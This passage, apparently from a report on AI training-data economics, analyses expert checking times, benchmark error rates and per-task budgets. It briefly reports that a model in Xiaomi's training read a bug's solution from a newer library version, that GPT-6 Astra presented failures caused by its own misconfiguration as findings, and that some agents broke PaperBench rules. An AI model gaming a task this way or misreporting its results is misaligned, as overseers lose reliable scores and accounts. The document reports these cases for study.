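The last row assumes that five companies buy all the data and that Anthropic buys an equal share, which nobody has reported. Anthropic's total spending limits how far off this could be. *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. The remaining $2.9 billion had to cover staff, expert data and everything else. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* can't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending.

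The narrow comparison is useful to someone who wants to train one more model with known methods, because it shows that good data can be the larger part of the cost. The whole budget matters more to a laboratory deciding whether it can afford more checking. One percent of Anthropic's annualized compute spending is $400 million, which would buy about three million expert hours at $135 each. That is more than 60% of the hours that Mercor's contractors worked in the first half of 2026. The largest laboratories could therefore pay for much more checking without noticeably changing their total costs, if enough qualified people were willing to do it.

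### Does expert data drive progress?

A laboratory has more reason to pay for expert hours if they improve its models. People who follow the industry disagree about how much expert hours improve models.

DePue argues that data now limits progress more than compute does. Models improved for years because the internet supplied free text, but only about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of useful public text exist, and laboratories will soon have used them. Reinforcement learning let laboratories also train models on mathematics and programming problems that a program can grade, but DePue expects the hard ones to run out too. Much of the remaining knowledge is in private files or in people's heads. DePue thinks models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if laboratories had equally good data for those fields.

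DePue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, which would require spending to nearly double every year from $7 billion. The forecast includes licences for private data as well as expert work. One reason DePue gives for the growth is that data becomes more valuable as models approach full competence. A dataset that improves a model by one percentage point may be worth little at first, but a great deal if it lets the model do a whole job without help.

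The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the way models learn. A model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, so it first needs expert examples of each skill. Patel cites vendors' adverts for people who can polish Word files or draft securities filings, and estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

Patel also argues that if training methods were the main source of progress, competitors would take longer to catch up, because they can train on a closed model's public answers but can't see how its developer trained it. Epoch AI found that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by only about four months. But this short gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's answers reflect the methods used to train it. A competitor that trains on those answers gets some of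 the benefit of the methods without learning what they were.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued against Patel in the debate *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Greenblatt estimated that leading laboratories spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Reinforcement learning tasks have improved greatly since 2024, but Greenblatt credits this mainly to researchers learning which tasks to build and to AI systems now doing much of the building. Greenblatt thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference.

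Greenblatt also estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who write or label individual items had stayed at about $100 million a year. At $135 an hour, that budget buys about 740,000 hours. It is 7% of the $1.4 billion that each buyer would spend today if five buyers spent equal amounts, although the $1.4 billion includes things other than expert labour.

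Greenblatt thinks most of the labelling that laboratories pay people to do requires sound general judgement more than expertise the model lacks. Skills also seem to transfer between fields. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, even at tasks that are hard to grade, such as writing essays.

Patel replied that something can be essential even if it accounts for a small share of spending. Oil is about 1.5% of GDP, but the economy would stop without it. This is a good answer to the argument from budgets alone, but it doesn't rebut the 25% estimate, because Greenblatt's hypothetical laboratory keeps its first $100 million of expert data. An economy with somewhat less oil would adapt. Expert data could likewise be indispensable even if the latest billion dollars of it added little.

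The two also had different years in mind. Patel said that in 2022 it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at programming without human experts. That is plausible, since models then were poor at writing their own training tasks. Current models are much better at this, and vendors use them too. According to Foody, Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which presumably exclude contractors' pay.

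Patel's most direct evidence is how much laboratories are willing to pay. Patel cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks and simulated software. The vendors' growth in 2026 also supports Patel's view, because laboratories were buying more expert work while AI systems were becoming better at replacing it. But laboratories' budgets are so large that this spending is also compatible with Greenblatt's view. If expert data costs a laboratory 3% or 4% as much as its compute, buying it makes sense even if it speeds up progress by only a few percent.

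DePue and Greenblatt disagree most clearly about Anthropic. DePue attributes its lead in cybersecurity to a focused effort to collect data and build tasks for that field. Greenblatt's impression is that Anthropic hasn't hired many cybersecurity experts or mathematicians to label data, and that its models became good at both subjects anyway. Both could be right if Anthropic's own researchers and models built most of the tasks. Anthropic hasn't published records of who wrote the tasks and how many hours it took, which would settle the disagreement.

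### What would test the two views

Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, are running an experiment to separate the effects of data and methods. They train models on the best 2026 data with the best training recipe of each year since 2019, and then apply the current recipe to each year's data. Comparing the two series should show how much of the improvement came from each. Greenblatt objects that better data is often a product of research. The text used in pre-training has improved mainly because researchers learned to filter it, and very little because companies paid experts to write more. A large effect of data in this experiment would therefore be weak evidence of the value of expert hours.

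Greenblatt proposed a comparison that better isolates the effect of expert hours. One team would use today's post-training methods with internet data and very little expert help, while another would use 2024 methods with a great deal of expert help. Greenblatt expects the first team to do quite well. However, Greenblatt would have a current model, Claude Mythos 5, build the training material. Earlier expert work helped train Mythos 5, so the team with few experts would still benefit from that work. It is also unclear whether a model can build material that trains a model better than itself.

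A laboratory could run a simpler version by leaving one field's expert data out of a training run. If it removed all the tasks lawyers wrote and the model's legal work still improved almost as much as before, that would support Greenblatt. If the model's legal work improved much less, that would support DePue and Patel.

The result would depend on how the laboratory graded the legal work. A model trained without lawyers might write equally fluent advice and pass an AI grader's rubric while making more of the errors that only a lawyer would notice. To compare those errors, the laboratory would have to pay lawyers for enough time to read the cases and examine both models' answers.

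## How long a careful check takes and what short checks miss

A careful check can take a few minutes or several working days, depending on how long the item is, how much the checker has to read first, and whether they test its substance or only look for obvious faults. Laboratories rarely publish how long their experts spend on training data. Benchmark builders provide better timings because they describe how they reviewed their questions, which outsiders can later inspect.

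### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, built with the vendor Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions and nearly 1,000 expert contributors, according to the University of Sydney (2026). One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes and accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. Experts then reviewed the submissions but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes. In five minutes, an expert can see whether a question about hummingbird tendons is clearly worded and its answer sounds plausible, but probably can't find and read the anatomical literature.

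In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, tried its agents on the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and noticed that some official answers looked wrong. It then compared the answers with published research, using AI analysis and human experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers to text-only questions in the two subjects. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

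One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and each decayed in about a millisecond. Theorists expect it would be a solid at room temperature and too reactive to count as noble. Someone who checks only that oganesson is in the noble gas column of the periodic table would approve the answer, because rejecting it requires asking whether the element belongs in the comparison.

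"Humanity's Last Exam" was revised in September 2025 in response to FutureHouse. The revision reports an error rate of about 18% from the exam team's own review of a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions. The rate rose to 25%, just below FutureHouse's range, when one expert's objection was enough to count a question as disputed. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore seems to come from the rule for settling disagreements.

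Some of those disagreements are hard to settle. One disputed question depended on whether snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, had ever fed on certain New Zealand species. No snakeflies live in New Zealand now, but the *Encyclopedia of Insects* records that people introduced them around the end of the 19th century and that they failed to establish themselves. This weakens the case for ruling out such feeding without showing that the answer is wrong, so two experts could fairly mark the question differently.

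Even at 18%, nearly one in five of these answers was wrong or disputed after experts had reviewed them. The rule that models had to fail probably contributed. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, that models get 80% of the sound questions right, and that they happen to match a wrong official answer 10% of the time. Of 1,000 submissions, 950 are sound and models fail 190 of them. Models also "fail" 45 of the 50 flawed ones. The questions that survive are therefore

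45 ÷ (190 + 45) ≈ 19%

flawed, almost four times the original rate. The numbers are invented, but a laboratory that keeps only the training tasks its model usually fails will collect bad tasks in the same way. These tasks need more checking than the ones it throws out.

More checking would have been expensive. Spending two hours on each of the 2,500 final questions, at $135 an hour, would have cost $675,000, more than all the prizes combined. This exam is not unusual. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI graded four other benchmarks in October 2026 and judged one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch AI could not reach a verdict on another four because too little information about them was public.

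### From minutes to days

The quickest published times are for marking many copies of one familiar task. In *Semi-automated rubrics for evidence-based medicine assessment* (Magro, 2026), a single grader marked a research assignment for first-year medical students in seven minutes per student, or five once the rubric added up the scores automatically. About 100 students did the assignment each year, so the grader rarely had to work out afresh what a good answer would be. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), clinicians did have to work that out for AI-written notes about individual patients, and they spent 17.7 minutes on each rubric.

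A half-hour check may achieve very little if the checker is from the wrong field. In 2023, Rein, Hou and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. To validate the questions, they had skilled people from other fields answer them without seeing the correct answers. These people spent more than 30 minutes on each question on average, with full web access, and got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

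People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field answered 65% of the questions correctly, or 74% after excluding clear mistakes they recognised in retrospect. The remaining 26% could be faulty questions or mistakes the experts still didn't recognise. When an expert's blind answer disagrees with the official one, at least one of them is wrong, and finding out which takes more expert time.

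*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest record of checking times for ordinary professional work. It describes OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional produced. For a subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation read the request and any attached files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work by people and by models. Grading a task for the first time took an expert 109 minutes on average, about a quarter of the 404 minutes that the experts estimated it takes to do the task.

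At $135 an hour, a 109-minute review costs $245. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the cost at $86, but they used median wages for each occupation and note that people this experienced probably cost more. To evaluate one model, they sampled three answers to each of the 220 tasks and had three experts grade every answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons. The average comparison took over an hour, so evaluating one model took roughly 2,000 expert hours if the experts did each comparison separately.

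Reviewing also uses up most of the time that a model saves. GPT-5 finished these tasks about 90 times faster than a person, or in about four and a half minutes. Its work beat the human expert's 39% of the time. If an expert reviews everything it produces and redoes the other 61%, the average task takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 11% less than the expert would need alone. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, reviewing and redoing took longer than starting from scratch. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work whenever they see it, so a laboratory that wanted reliable results might save even less.

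GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other on 71% of comparisons, about as often as the generalists who compared answers for InstructGPT (73%). Agreement is a poor measure of how careful a check was, so the similar rates don't show that the experts' extra time was wasted. Two graders can agree because they both missed the same flaw, and GDPval's graders also judged style, layout and relevance, on which careful people can differ.

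Research takes longest to check. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents published machine learning papers and asked them to write code that reproduced the results. An expert took tens of hours to grade one attempt. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items, about 416 per paper. The team divided the requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each item in less than 15 minutes. At six minutes per item, grading one attempt would take about 42 hours and cost a laboratory about $5,600.

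Each rubric also took an expert several full days to write, and the team went through it with one of the paper's original authors. An AI grader could then mark an attempt for about $66. It scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which a perfect grader gets 1 and random guessing got 0.49. Starace and colleagues say it was less accurate than an expert.

| Item | Checker | Time per item | Reliability | Source |
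|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question in biology or chemistry | Expert reviewers | Full check optional beyond 5 minutes | 18% to 29% wrong or disputed afterwards | Phan and colleagues; FutureHouse |
| Medical student's assignment | One grader | 5 to 7 minutes | Only one grader, so no agreement figure | Magro |
| Rubric for a patient note | Clinicians | 17.7 minutes | Rankings from two clinicians' rubrics correlated at 0.38 to 0.57 | Shah and colleagues |
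| Graduate-level science question | Skilled people from other fields | Over 30 minutes | 34% right (experts in the field: 65%) | Rein and colleagues |
| Professional work product | Experts in the occupation | 109 minutes at first review | 71% agreement | Patwardhan and colleagues |
| Replication of a research paper | Machine-learning experts | Tens of hours | Used as the standard for judging AI graders | Starace and colleagues |

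The reliability figures can't be ranked against each other because they measure different things. The review times are easier to compare, and they rise mainly with the amount of material. But these times are averages over very different items. GDPval's tasks take from half an hour to 100 hours to complete, so a laboratory that allowed the average 109 minutes for every review would give some items too much time and others far too little.

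### Which flaws a quick check finds

A checker can find some flaws without understanding the subject, such as a missing file, a column that doesn't add up or a citation to a paper that doesn't exist. Each can be found by looking in one place. Models can increasingly find such flaws themselves. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to convert its pages to images and look at them before submitting.

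As models remove these flaws, an answer's polish becomes a worse guide to its quality. A researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse some data and write an article about the results. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the article looked fine on the surface but had so many problems with style and factual accuracy that the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch.

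A wrong premise is much harder to find because everything built on it can be correct. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, for example, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model could answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

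The percentages in such a report can be accurate and the charts can match the data. To find the mistake, a checker has to wonder why so many runs failed, open the records of individual runs, see that they stop in the middle, and trace this to a limit in the settings. Someone who has run similar experiments might suspect the limit at once, but another reader would need much longer or would accept the finding.

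Omissions are also hard to catch, because the checker has no sentence to examine. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027. After that, she would no longer meet the requirement to have lived in the home for two of the five years before the sale.

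A checker who verified every statement in that answer would find no errors, but a tax specialist would look for the deadline because property sales often fall through. Surge sells expert work, so it has a commercial interest in examples like this one, but the tax rule is real and omitting the deadline could cost a client a lot of money.

A mathematical proof can fail at a step that looks routine. For example, dividing both sides of an equation by x − y is valid unless x equals y. If the proof ruled out that case ten pages earlier, the step is fine; otherwise the whole argument may fail. The checker has to keep track of every condition from the beginning to know which is true, and that takes far longer than reading the line.

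Finding other flaws requires tools. Starace and colleagues write that, in practice, nobody can fully verify code without running it, so they ran each agent's code on a fresh machine before grading the results. They also tried a cheaper version of the benchmark in which the grader only reads the code. OpenAI's o1 scored 43% on the code-only version and 24% on the full one. Its scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so reading the code was a weak guide to which attempts would work. The comparison is imperfect because agents in the code-only version didn't have to run their experiments.

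The same project banned agents from using the original authors' code. A program searched the agents' logs for banned websites, and people reviewed what it flagged and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. A grader who looked only at the final code would have had trouble telling the disqualified runs from those that followed the rules.

Automatic tests also miss problems. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares tests with manual review on 18 programming tasks, which had taken the software's maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. An AI agent often wrote code that worked but was unusable as it stood because of other problems, such as poor quality or too few accompanying tests. Tests can be too narrow to catch even code that doesn't work. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, didn't thoroughly test code on unusual inputs, and an audit estimated that it overstated how often models'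 code was correct by about 31%.

Epoch AI's own tests suggest that work can meet most items on a rubric and still not be acceptable. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's regular work, including designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the rubric items, but Hong and colleagues write that all of those outputs would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted them. They add that the models may have earned their points mostly on the easier items, for example by suggesting promising research directions without turning them into workable experiments.

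Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks. That index relies mostly on questions that a program can grade, and it did not show the 17-point difference that people found by reading the work. With so few tasks, some of that difference may be due to chance.

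### How the catch rate grows with time

A simple formula helps in thinking about how much an extra hour is worth. Let p(t) be the catch rate, the probability that a check lasting t minutes finds a flaw that is present:

p(t) = c(1 − e^(−t/τ))

Here c is the share of flaws that this checker could ever find, and τ is the number of minutes they take to find about 63% of those flaws. The formula assumes that each findable flaw not yet found has the same chance of being found in every minute of the search. It is a teaching model, and nobody has fitted it to data on expert checks of AI training material.

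With c = 0.6 and τ = 60 minutes, and an expert hour at $135, it gives these values:

| Length of check | Flaws caught | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5% | $11 |
| 30 minutes | 24% | $68 |
| 1 hour | 38% | $135 |
| 2 hours | 52% | $270 |
| 4 hours | 59% | $540 |

The checker catches 38% of the flaws in the first hour, another 14 points in the second and only two more in the fourth. This checker would never catch more than 60%, however long the check took. In GPQA, people from outside the field had a low ceiling, c. They did barely better than guessing after half an hour with web access, and another half-hour would probably not have helped much.

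Taken literally, the formula favours very short checks. Suppose 20 items in a batch of 100 are flawed. Checking each item for five minutes costs $1,125 and finds about one flaw. Checking each for an hour costs $13,500 and finds between seven and eight, or about $1,800 per flaw. The five-minute check costs less per flaw, but it leaves about 19 of the 20 flawed items in the training data.

This advantage disappears if the checker has to read before they can find anything, as GDPval's graders did. If reading the request and its files takes the first 20 minutes, a five-minute check catches nothing and an hour-long check catches 29% of flaws. The cost per flaw found is lowest for checks of about an hour. A laboratory that pays for ten-minute checks of long documents may therefore be getting almost nothing for its money, even though it has a record of a qualified person approving every item.

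The formula also treats all flaws alike, but wrong premises take much longer to find than formatting errors. Suppose a checker can eventually find every formatting error, with τ = 3 minutes, but only half of the wrong premises, with τ = 180 minutes. In five minutes they catch 81% of the formatting errors and just over 1% of the wrong premises. In four hours they would catch 37% of the wrong premises. A five-minute review can therefore make a batch of data look much cleaner while leaving in nearly all of its serious mistakes.

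In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya and colleagues had five radiologists read scans at their normal speed and then about twice as fast. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and in 16 of 60 at the faster speed. The study was small, and reading a scan is a more practised skill than checking an unfamiliar answer from a model. But these were specialists doing their everyday work, and halving their time more than doubled their major misses. A laboratory could run a similar experiment cheaply by planting known flaws in a few hundred items and giving comparable experts 5, 30 or 120 minutes with each.

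Such an experiment could also measure whether a laboratory should buy longer checks or more checkers. Suppose four people check an item for an hour each. Together they catch about 85% of flaws if their blind spots are unrelated, but if their blind spots are identical they catch 59%, the same as one person working for four hours. Four chemists who learned from the same textbooks may have nearly the same blind spots, and replacing one of them with a statistician could find more flaws than giving all four another hour.

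## How many hours a training run can pay for per example

A laboratory can easily afford four hours of a chemist's time on one question, but whether it can afford that for every question depends on the budget B, the share s of the budget spent on checking, the price per hour P, the number of items N, and the number k of people who check each item independently.

The laboratory spends sB on checking, which buys sB/P hours. It has to divide those hours among N × k separate checks, so each check can last

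h = sB / (P · N · k)

hours. The identity assumes that every check gets the same amount of time and that every paid hour goes into checking, although vendors and laboratories reject some of the work they pay for.

### A $100 million budget

Suppose a laboratory has $100 million to spend on expert-made tasks for reinforcement learning (RL). That is about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If half the money goes to checking at $135 an hour, it buys about 370,000 hours. With 100,000 tasks and two checkers for each,

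h = (0.5 × $100,000,000) / ($135 × 100,000 × 2) ≈ 1.85 hours

or 111 minutes. The experts who graded professional work for GDPval took 109 minutes on average for a first review, so this budget could pay for a serious review of ordinary professional tasks. It would not go far on attempts to reproduce research papers. At 42 hours per check, the money would run out after about 4,400 of them.

The 100,000 tasks are an assumption, and published training sets vary widely in size. *QUEST* (2026) describes a research agent whose developers set aside 864 tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) used 37,484 machine-made tasks. Experts did not write these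 tasks one by one, so a laboratory that relied on expert authors would probably have fewer.

The table changes one or more of the assumptions in the $100 million case and keeps the rest.

| Change | Hours bought | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370,000 | 1 hour 51 minutes |
| Physicians at $270 an hour | 185,000 | 56 minutes |
| Attorneys at $600 an hour | 83,000 | 25 minutes |
| One-fifth of the budget for checking | 148,000 | 44 minutes |
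| One checker per task | 370,000 | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| 24,667 tasks | 370,000 | 7 hours 30 minutes |
| 1 million tasks | 370,000 | 11 minutes |
| 1 million tasks, physicians, one-fifth for checking | 74,000 | 2 minutes 13 seconds |

Doubling the price, the number of tasks or the number of checkers halves the length of each check. But the most expensive experts in the table cost only about four times as much as the cheapest, while the number of items can vary by a factor of a thousand or more. The time available for a check therefore depends mostly on what the laboratory counts as an item.

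### Checking tasks or checking rollouts

If a laboratory uses each of 100,000 tasks in five training runs, and the model attempts each task 64 times per run, the runs produce 32 million rollouts in total. With one checker per rollout, the same 370,000 hours allow about 42 seconds for each.

Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through 175 words in that time. At three-quarters of a word per token, roughly the ratio for English prose, a rollout of 130,000 tokens is nearly 100,000 words. Reading it would take six and a half hours and cost about $880. Even a five-minute check of each of the 32 million rollouts would cost $360 million, more than three times the whole budget.

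A laboratory gets more from an hour spent checking a task than from an hour spent checking its rollouts, because one faulty rubric can distort the scores of all 320 rollouts. The laboratory also pays to check a task only once, however often it uses it, whereas every training run produces new rollouts. If two experts spend 111 minutes each on a task, that is only about 42 seconds per rollout, but they can spend all 222 minutes on the prompt and the grader.

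Some flaws in a task only show up when a model attempts it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained two models on coding, office work, design and cybersecurity. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in an old version of pytest, a program for testing Python code. The model installed a newer version and read the solution there. An expert could have approved the task's wording and tests without realising that the model could do this.

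Xiaomi looked for such shortcuts before training and closed the ones it found. Confirmed cases then stayed below 2% of rollouts during the final run. Even 1% of 32 million rollouts would be 320,000, so a laboratory cannot rely only on checking tasks before training. It also cannot afford to have experts read every rollout.

### Mechanize's argument for expensive tasks

A laboratory could avoid too little checking by spending more on each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue for this in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, because training on a task costs far more than people tend to assume. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells such tasks and would benefit if laboratories agreed.

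Their calculation, from August 2025, starts with the price of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which cost $15 per million output tokens. Transcripts of rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, averaged about 20,000 tokens. In Mechanize's experience, frontier training tasks already averaged about 100,000. Epoch AI had observed that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens per rollout by the following summer:

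500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 per task

$480 × 5 uses = $2,400 over the life of the task

The figure of 64 rollouts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, and Erdil and colleagues call five uses a conservative guess. With the 100,000-token transcripts of August 2025, the lifetime total is $480, so they thought it was already inefficient to pay much less than about $500 for a task.

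Erdil and colleagues then argue that data and compute are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful. A laboratory that runs $2,400 of compute on a $100 task saves a little on the task but may waste most of the compute. They therefore predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and would shift from large numbers of cheap contractors to full-time experts who spend months on individually crafted tasks.

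If a laboratory did match $2,400 of compute with $2,400 of expert work, it could buy about 18 hours per task at $135 an hour. That is enough for two experts to spend a full working day each checking the task thoroughly. Spread over the 320 rollouts, however, it is only three minutes and 20 seconds each, which is too little to check them all. More rollouts would not change the time per rollout, because the matching budget would grow in the same proportion.

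### The same calculation in late 2026

The best models now cost more per token than Grok 4 did. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same price for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for the previous version. At $40, Mechanize's 500,000-token rollout would cost $20, and a task's lifetime compute would cost $6,400.

But transcripts may not have grown as Mechanize expected. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens in an October 2026 report, close to Mechanize's figure for frontier tasks fourteen months earlier. Xiaomi mixed long and short tasks and penalised successful rollouts that were needlessly long. The largest American laboratories may train on longer rollouts. However, OpenAI presents both models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as getting better results on demanding tasks with fewer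 output tokens, so harder work does not always mean longer transcripts.

The number of rollouts also varies. Xiaomi used 16 per prompt. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared 5 rollouts with 64 on school mathematics and found that both led to similar peak performance, though 64 improved the model more per problem and 5 improved it more per unit of compute early in training. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) found that the best number of rollouts rises with the compute budget and then levels off, at a point that depends on the model and problem difficulty.

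The table shows how much these assumptions matter. The last two columns give the expert time a laboratory could buy at $135 an hour if it spent as much on experts as on compute.

| Assumptions | Cost per rollout | Compute per task over five uses | Expert time per task | Expert time per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 tokens at $15, 64 rollouts (Mechanize) | $7.50 | $2,400 | 18 hours | 3 min 20 s |
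| 500,000 tokens at $40, 64 rollouts | $20.00 | $6,400 | 47 hours | 8 min 53 s |
| 130,000 tokens at $40, 64 rollouts | $5.20 | $1,664 | 12 hours | 2 min 19 s |
| 130,000 tokens at $40, 16 rollouts | $5.20 | $416 | 3 hours | 2 min 19 s |

All four rows use list prices, which are a rough guide to what a rollout costs the laboratory. Erdil and colleagues chose them because a laboratory could have sold the same computing time to customers. That reasoning holds only if customers would have bought the extra tokens at full price. OpenAI charges 40% less for some background requests that can wait eight hours, and no customer is waiting for a training rollout. List prices may therefore overstate the laboratory's cost.

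However, the calculation also leaves out all costs other than generating the rollouts. For its larger model, Xiaomi spent 43.8% of its reinforcement learning compute on generating rollouts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on AI grading, so the full cost of a rollout was more than twice the cost of generating it.

Xiaomi's total spending allows an estimate of the cost per rollout that doesn't depend on list prices. It spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the larger model, with 1,568 prompts in each training step. If the run lasted 30 steps, the period covered by Xiaomi's log of interruptions, it used about 753,000 rollouts at roughly $3.45 each. That amount would buy 92 seconds of an expert's time. The AI grading cost about 44 cents per rollout, which would buy 12 seconds.

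### What laboratories pay for a task

Actual prices are mostly lower than Mechanize predicted. Several people told Barber and Denain that tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000, with rare prices of $20,000 for especially complex software engineering. These interviews took place in early 2026 at the latest, before the year covered by Mechanize's prediction had ended, so we can't tell from them whether the prediction was right. Barber and Denain quote Mechanize's $2,400 compute estimate, so their article is not independent support for it.

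At $135 an hour, $200 buys about an hour and a half of expert time and $2,000 buys about 15 hours. These hours have to cover writing the prompt, preparing any files, building the grader and checking the result. The $100 million case works out to $1,000 per task, in the middle of the reported range, and $500 of that is for checking.

The average GDPval task takes 404 minutes of work, which would cost $909. Two reviews would add $490, bringing the total to about $1,400 before anyone had written a rubric. A $200 task could not include even one such review, so it must be a smaller piece of work, use cheaper labour or rely heavily on software, unless the vendor is selling it to several customers.

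Selling the same task to several laboratories can give a vendor much more money to check it. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A vendor that sells a task to four laboratories for $500 each has $2,000 to cover making and checking it. A laboratory that pays $2,000 for exclusive rights may therefore get no more checking than each of those four did.

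Some of the budget also goes to simulated software. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and report that OpenAI bought hundreds of them. Three hundred would cost $6 million. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging program. If that copy supported 300 tasks, it would add $1,000 to the cost of each one, which is the entire budget per task in the $100 million case.

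Laboratories may not have bought many tasks at these prices. One researcher described contracts of $300,000 to $500,000. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract buys 400 tasks, and a laboratory would need 250 such contracts to buy 100,000. But Barber and Denain also cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on simulated software and tasks within a year. That budget could pay for a million $1,000 tasks, though some of the money would go on the software.

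### Why high compute costs don't require equal spending on tasks

A bad task can waste expensive compute, as Erdil and colleagues argue, but that doesn't mean a laboratory should spend about as much on the task as on the compute. They compare a cheap task to cheap tyres on a Ferrari, but even excellent tyres cost a small fraction of the price of the car.

A simple formula makes the same point. Suppose the value of a training run is

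V = D^a × C^b

where D is spending on tasks and C is spending on compute. The two are complements, and if either is zero the run is worth nothing. For a fixed total budget, the laboratory gets the most value when D/C = a/b. If a = 0.1 and b = 1, it should spend a tenth as much on tasks as on compute. For $2,400 of compute that is $240, or less than two hours of expert time.

In this model, a laboratory that spends five times as much on compute should also spend five times as much on tasks. That partly supports Mechanize's prediction that the two will rise together. But the laboratory could spend the extra money on five times as many tasks at the same price. Erdil and colleagues predict a higher price for each task, which also requires assuming that better tasks are worth more than additional ones.

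It can also be right to spend more on data than on compute. Zhu and Kang discuss MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model trained on about 140,000 samples with $500,000 of compute, or $3.57 per sample. Spending the same amount on expert work would buy 95 seconds per sample, which is hardly enough to read a difficult problem. Zhu and Kang assume that a human-labelled sample would cost $100, so the data would cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. MiniMax did not publish its data costs, so the ratio is hypothetical. But an expert needs the same time to write a good task however little compute the laboratory later uses on it.

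For checking in particular, a laboratory should keep paying for longer checks until another minute costs more than it is likely to save. Suppose that 20% of tasks have a flaw, that each flawed task wastes its entire $2,400 of compute, and that catching the flaw prevents the loss. The previous section's illustrative checker catches 38% of flaws in the first hour and another 14 points in the second. The first hour saves an average of

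0.20 × 0.38 × $2,400 ≈ $182

and costs $135, so it is worth paying for. The second hour saves only $67. On these assumptions, the best length for a check is

t = τ × ln( f · c · L / (P · τ) )

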